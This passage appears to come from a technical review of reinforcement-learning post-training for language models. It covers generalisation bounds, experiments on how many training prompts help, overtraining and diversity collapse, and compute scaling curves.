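With 64 rollouts per prompt, the factor 1 + 1/√k raises the mathematics penalty from 7.7 to 8.6 points. Zhu and colleagues also estimated training accuracy from a random sample of 4,096 prompts, which adds 2.2 points, for a total of 10.9. Doubling the number of training prompts would reduce the total to 8.3, and halving the length of the description would have almost the same effect. Reducing the original 7.7-point penalty to 1 point would take about 27 million prompts.

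These calculations keep the student and its training accuracy fixed. The extra prompts tighten the guarantee, but they don't by themselves make the student better at mathematics.

In the experiments, training used only a small part of the data. Each run had 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 different prompts. One teacher run and one student run together used less than 6% of the mathematics set. The other prompts still count towards n, because the theorem requires only the model's average score on the whole set. Adding another 456,285 prompts would therefore improve the guarantee even if no run trained on them.

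Unused prompts can also provide a simpler and much better guarantee. If 4,096 of them play no part in training or choosing the model, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the finished model's accuracy to within 1.9 points, with 95% confidence. This requires no compression, so it works for the more accurate teacher too. A compression bound is useful when there are no prompts to spare, or when the aim is to explain why a training score can be trustworthy.

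The guarantee applies to the compressed student, not the teacher, and only on new prompts from the training distribution. It also requires that the pretrained model did not depend on the training prompts. That is doubtful for public mathematics problems, since Qwen3.5-4B may have seen some of them during pretraining. Nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

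To get a guarantee for a different distribution, a developer needs checked examples from it. Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three domains in this way, and nine of the twelve guarantees were above the original model's accuracy. The mathematics student transferred best, with a guarantee on general knowledge 25.9 points above the original model's score. The Text-to-SQL student did worst on mathematics, where its guarantee was 4 points below the original model's score.

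### Bounds for learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a learned reward model usually replaces the verifier, and the training objective subtracts a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. Two papers from early 2026 give generalisation bounds for this setting.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use algorithmic stability in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. A training method is stable if replacing one training prompt barely changes how well the resulting policy does on any prompt. The policy then can't depend heavily on the peculiarities of single prompts, so its training score is close to its true performance. This argument avoids a union bound over the whole policy class.

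If training has access to the true reward, and that reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, then the same parameter setting is best for every prompt. If the prompts are also varied enough to involve every feature, training finds exactly the right parameters once the number of prompts, n, passes a threshold, and adding more prompts does not improve the policy.

Li and colleagues show that when the prompts don't cover every feature, the policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, however many features there are. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the uncovered part of any new prompt's features shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which means that a large training set leaves little that is new. The guarantee for gradient ascent needs about n² steps to reach this rate, and the guarantee for its stochastic version needs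 about n⁴. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million and 10^16 steps respectively. The supporting experiments are small simulations with up to 32 features.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow the reward model to be wrong. For a policy fixed in advance, they bound the difference between the measured objective and the true one by

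(1 + 2βτ)·(1 + 1/√k)·√( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ) + A·e + β·c.

The first term is the sampling error from n prompts with k rollouts each. The KL penalty has strength β and depends on the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. Training programs often clip this log ratio between −τ and τ because rare extreme values make training unstable.

The term A·e is the error from reward shift. The factor e is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the kind of answers it learned from, and A measures how far the current policy's answers have moved from those. A is the square root of the average squared importance weight, which can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. In the last term, c is the average amount that clipping removes from the logarithm.

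Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, β = 0.1, τ = 5, k = 8 and δ = 0.05. Increasing the number of prompts from 10,000 to a million reduces the sampling term from 0.040 to 0.004. But if e = 0.05 and A = 3, the reward-shift term is 0.15 in both cases. More prompts don't reduce the clipping term either, but the threshold that minimises the bound clips fewer answers, about 0.4% with a million prompts compared with 4% with 10,000.

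When the policy was trained on the same prompts, Tang and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes version of the sampling term. For a model with billions of weights, this term is small only if the trained policy stays close to a prior fixed in advance. Zhu and colleagues used compression to solve this problem.

RLVR has no reward-shift term if its verifier never makes mistakes. With a learned reward, human judgements of the current policy's answers can reduce both e and A, so they may help more than additional prompts once the sampling term is small.

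## What happens to measured performance when training prompts are added

The most direct way to find out what extra prompts are worth is to train the same model on different amounts of data and test each version on new questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, did this with two Qwen2.5 language models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used GRPO to train each model on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of a benchmark's training questions. They also trained a version on the test questions themselves. For the larger model, test accuracy in per cent was:

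| Benchmark | Before training | 10% of prompts | 20% | 50% | All prompts | Trained on the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 42.8 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

MATH and DeepScaler contain mostly competition mathematics, and HeadQA has multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical board exams. On MATH, a tenth of the prompts gave 4.8 of the 5.2 points that the whole training set gave. The other nine tenths added 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error, and they added as little on DeepScaler. More prompts did help on GSM8K, where 3.0 of the 3.3 points came after the first tenth, and on HeadQA, where the last nine tenths added 2.3 points. (The starting score for HeadQA may be wrong. The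 paper gives exactly the same figure, for both model sizes, as the result of a different training method.)

If the shortfall from finite data shrinks like 1/√n, ten times as many prompts remove 68% of it. The 0.4-point gain on MATH then implies a shortfall of only 0.6 points with a tenth of the prompts. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 4.3 points and predicted scores of 90.0% and 91.2% for the two intermediate training-set sizes, close to the measured 89.6% and 91.1%. The GSM8K results are compatible with 1/√n, but four measurements are too few to distinguish it from other curves that flatten.

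The improvement on GSM8K may also come partly from longer training. Chen and colleagues made five passes over the data, so a model trained on a tenth of the prompts would also have taken about a tenth of the steps.

### What training on the test set measures

Chen and colleagues define the Oracle Performance Gap as the difference between the last two columns, divided by the last column. The gap was at most 1.1% for both models on all four benchmarks, and below 1.6% when they tried another training algorithm, a Llama model, and questions about medicine and logic. They conclude that the training and test questions are too alike for these benchmarks to show whether a method generalises.

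The results also suggest that optimisation may be limiting performance. A model that memorised the test answers would score close to 100%, but the one trained on the MATH test set reached only 74.0%. It practised on the test questions themselves, so estimation error can't explain its remaining mistakes. A network with 7 billion weights has room for the answers, so the most likely cause is the optimisation, which used five passes, a small learning rate and a penalty for drifting from the original model. If this also limits the model trained on all the ordinary prompts, more prompts won't help it.

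The comparison with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers, supports the same conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.0% on the test after imitating worked solutions to the MATH training questions, and 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions instead. So the test set contains something to memorise, and GRPO, which gets at most one bit of information from each answer, learns little of it. This is only rough evidence, because both scores are below the 68.8% the model scored before any fine-tuning.

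On DeepScaler, training on half of the ordinary prompts gave a slightly higher score than training on the test set, so the test-set model's score is not an upper limit on what more data could achieve. Seeing the test questions gave no advantage under this training recipe, but a longer run or a better algorithm might still make use of more prompts.

### New prompts or more passes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a formula to 63 training runs, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their test loss L is the share of 500 held-out mathematics problems that a model gets wrong. For a model of a given size, it falls with the amount of training data D roughly as

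L = c·D^(−k).

The exponent k increases with model size but levels off as models grow. Its fitted value is between 0.11 and 0.13 for the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Doubling the data cuts the loss by 7 to 9% for the largest model, for example from 50% to about 46%, and by only 2 to 3.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. At these rates, the largest model would need roughly 200 to 600 times as much data to halve its loss.

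These exponents are far below the 0.5 of a 1/√n bound, but L also includes problems that the model would get wrong however much data it had. If L were a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n, the exponent at any point would be half of that term's share of L, so an exponent of 0.12 would mean a share of about a quarter. As the data grew, the share would shrink and the exponent would fall. If a hundredfold increase in data gave the same total improvement as with k = 0.12, the exponent would fall from 0.24 to 0.04. Tan and colleagues found nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes, which this form doesn't produce, although they report that an S-shaped curve also fits their data well.

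However, D counts the problems a model has processed so far in a run, not the size of its training set. Each curve follows one run, and the model processes problems in batches of 512, so D also measures the number of training steps. The model also received the problems in order from easiest to hardest. The curves therefore show how quickly a model learns during a run, but not whether it needed new problems to do so.

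Tan and colleagues tested this separately. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 50,000 problems, counting repeats, and in some runs used a smaller set repeated up to 100 times. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, even though 25 repeats left only about 2,000 different problems. The model clearly overfitted when about 500 problems were repeated 100 times.

The estimation error was already small with 2,000 problems, so most of this model's improvement along the curve must come from more training steps. Between 2,000 and 50,000 problems, the standard VC bound for d = 10 falls from 54 percentage points to 13, while the measured loss hardly changed.

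Extra rollouts can also partly replace prompts. For a given number of prompts, Tan and colleagues measured a lower loss with groups of 32 rollouts than with groups of 4, 8 or 16. Smaller groups did better when computing power was scarce.

### When only the training score improves

After enough passes over the same problems, a model's training score stops tracking its performance on new ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over the MATH training set. Training and validation accuracy rose together for the first five passes. After that, training accuracy climbed from 68.7% to 77.1% while validation accuracy stayed near 72%, so the training score overstated progress by about 8 points.

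The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% over the run, so most of the later training went to problems from which the model had little left to learn. New prompts might have helped at this stage, but the experiment didn't include any.

The extra passes reduced the variety of the model's solutions. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, the average success rate for single attempts on two harder mathematics benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model favour a few familiar methods on other problems. When the training program updated the model only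 on problems with no success in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that much of the rise in training reward can be unnecessary for test accuracy. Every ten steps, they kept only the largest component of the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This component has rank 1, so two lists of numbers can describe it. On a set of arithmetic puzzles, ordinary GRPO earned much higher training rewards than this restricted version, but its test accuracy was only marginally higher.

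The restricted version did worse on a safety benchmark, so it isn't a better training method. But it shows how a developer can misjudge progress by watching training rewards. In this case, the difference in reward between two methods was a poor predictor of which would do better on new puzzles.

Both studies used rewards that depend on correct answers. Training can fail differently when a model generates its own rewards, for instance by treating its most common answer as correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every such method tested. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. These rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers, so more prompts can't correct its confident mistakes.

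### Which prompts to add

The value of extra prompts also depends on how hard they are. Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Less*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of computer-generated puzzle. One version of each training set had only easy puzzles, and the other had equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones. Test accuracy in per cent was:

| Training set | Before training | 100 puzzles | 200 puzzles | 500 puzzles |
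| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Spatial, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Spatial, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

On counting puzzles, training on 100 mixed examples worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, which is the source of the paper's figure of "up to 5×" sample efficiency. On graph puzzles, easy examples were better at every size. The harder graphs needed long answers, and the model often reached its token limit before finishing.

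More data sometimes made the results worse. Accuracy on mixed counting puzzles fell from 44.2% to 35.5% as the training set grew from 100 to 500 puzzles. Every counting run had 300 steps, so the model practised each puzzle a fifth as often with the larger set. Validation rewards were still rising when training stopped, which suggests that the larger set needed a longer run. Estimation error doesn't explain the drop, since a larger sample from the same distribution should reduce it.

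Chance may also explain some of the differences between dataset sizes. Bauer and colleagues trained each version only once and tested the counting models on 200 puzzles, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The model trained on 100 easy counting puzzles scored 21.9%, well below the untrained model, after its training run became unstable halfway through.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* also tested the effect of difficulty by training separate models on each of five levels of MATH problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over all levels hardly depended on the training level. On the hardest problems, the version trained on that level scored 64% and the version trained on the easiest level scored 52%, but these problems were the first version's training set. In a related experiment with new problems of the same level, the scores were 52.5% and 50%, apparently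 a difference of one problem in 40. The smaller model benefited more clearly from hard training problems, scoring 47.5% against 32.5%, though this is still a difference of only about six problems.

Choosing individual prompts can also reduce the data needed for training. According to Bauer and colleagues, a 2025 method called LIMR ("Less is More for RL") estimated how much each problem contributed to learning, and 1,400 selected problems matched the results of 8,500 unselected ones. But if finding the best 1,400 problems requires running the model on all 8,500, the method saves training time but not data collection.

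In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues obtained gains in mathematical reasoning from a single training example. No bound based on the number of prompts can explain this, because with n = 1 even Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed policy is vacuous. More plausibly, the pretrained model already has useful methods, and training only makes it use them more often. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this process, in which training on one prompt makes the model more likely to choose a valid reasoning strategy. The analysis assumes that the strategy also helps with other problems. If it does, a few prompts can be enough to show which behaviour earns rewards, and further prompts of the same kind add little new information.

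### More of the same, or new kinds of task

The bounds cover only the task distribution that the prompts come from, so more prompts of the same kind may not help on other tasks.

In another experiment in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues trained models on 2,000 closely related mathematics problems, then tested them on five sets of 80 problems that were increasingly unlike the training set. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the most similar set, 5 on the middle one and 1.25 on the fourth. On the least similar set it lost 2.5 points, or two problems. The smaller model's results showed the same pattern, from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. The downward trend is more convincing than the losses on the least similar set, which are small for a set of 80 problems.

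Tan and colleagues found a similar limit. Training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics benchmarks, both easy and hard, but it barely changed results on programming and science questions and made some larger models worse at logic puzzles. The training distribution explains the flat curves on these tasks, and another 50,000 mathematics problems would probably not change them.

Adding a new kind of training task can help even when the task looks less relevant. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for two inputs that produce that output. They trained one model only on functions where several inputs give the same output. For a second model, half of the training tasks used functions with exactly one right input.

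The two models did about equally well on new functions of the original kind, where the first model's accuracy was roughly 90%, but they differed on harder tasks. On functions that change the length of the input, the first model's accuracy fell to 6%, and the second did much better. The first model had learned to work backwards through the code, and did so in 85% of its answers to the original kind of task. On most of the harder tests it did so in fewer than half of its answers, and otherwise guessed whole inputs one after another until it ran out of tokens. Tasks with a single answer reward working backwards more strongly, because a random guess is less likely to be right.

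A test on the original distribution would have shown almost no benefit from the new tasks. The first model had 50,000 training tasks, so its failure on harder tasks wasn't due to a small sample. When three quarters of the tasks had a single answer, the model worked backwards even more often, but it was less accurate than with an equal mixture because it had less practice at finding several answers.

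The benefit may extend beyond these puzzles, but the evidence for this is weaker. On six mathematics benchmarks, the model with mixed training averaged 39.8%, compared with 35.9% for the other trained model and 35.1% before training. Most of the difference between the two comes from three small tests totalling 100 problems, on which the model with mixed training solved about seven more.

### Scaling up computing power

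For the largest models, published curves usually show how performance grows with compute rather than with the number of prompts. Extra compute can go towards new prompts, but also towards more rollouts, longer answers or further passes over existing prompts. The curves therefore can't isolate the value of extra data, though they show how quickly the returns to RL diminish overall.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated the returns to inference compute and RL training compute from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Using 100 times as much inference compute, which lets a model write more before it answers, raised o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much RL training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as many points, so going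 from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. A later chart that also includes o3 supports this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

At that rate, each doubling of RL compute adds about 4.5 points. The value of one more unit of compute is therefore inversely proportional to the total, so a tenfold increase in compute makes it 10 times smaller. In the VC bound, ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold increase in samples makes the benefit of one more sample about 32 times smaller. In this range, measured returns to compute diminish more slowly than the bound's returns to data.

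RL was practical at first because it used little compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, which according to *Predictable GRPO* (2026) was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that perhaps one or two more large increases would be feasible. His data end with GPT-5, and he had to infer that model's RL compute. His estimate also applies to the training methods of the time, and a better algorithm could get more out of the same compute.

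Ord's straight line on a logarithmic axis can't continue forever, because scores can't exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) instead fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate R after an amount of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a run achieves 75% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid. The fits use new problems from the training distribution, so they measure progress on the kind of task the model trained on.

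Wolfe explains in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that the experiments mainly used a fixed collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted later results well. Several changes to the training method raised the ceiling A, including a different loss function, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, and dropping prompts once the model solved them more than 90% of the time. Since the collection of problems stayed the same, a shortage of prompts can't be the only reason the curves level off.

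Performance also depends on model size. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated to include these results, reports that a much larger model matched and then surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

The distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly like 1/C^B when C is far beyond C_mid. With B = 1/2, it would shrink like 1/√C, which resembles the 1/√n in the bounds. But B depends on how efficiently a particular method uses compute, so this resemblance would not show that estimation error was the cause.

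It is also hard to tell from a short run where the ceiling lies. Near the middle of the S-curve, performance rises almost in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, just as in Ord's charts. The slope there is

B·(R − R₀)·(A − R)/(A − R₀)

for each unit of ln C. It is largest halfway between R₀ and A, and small near both ends. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) could not determine A reliably from its runs, and fitted only the part of the curve before it levelled off. A run that ends early can therefore look as if it had no ceiling, and a slow start can look like a plateau.

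*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proves that, when training on a single prompt, both an S-curve and a straight line closely approximate the progress of RL over a limited range of compute. A curve that flattens as compute grows is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the model has run out of useful data.
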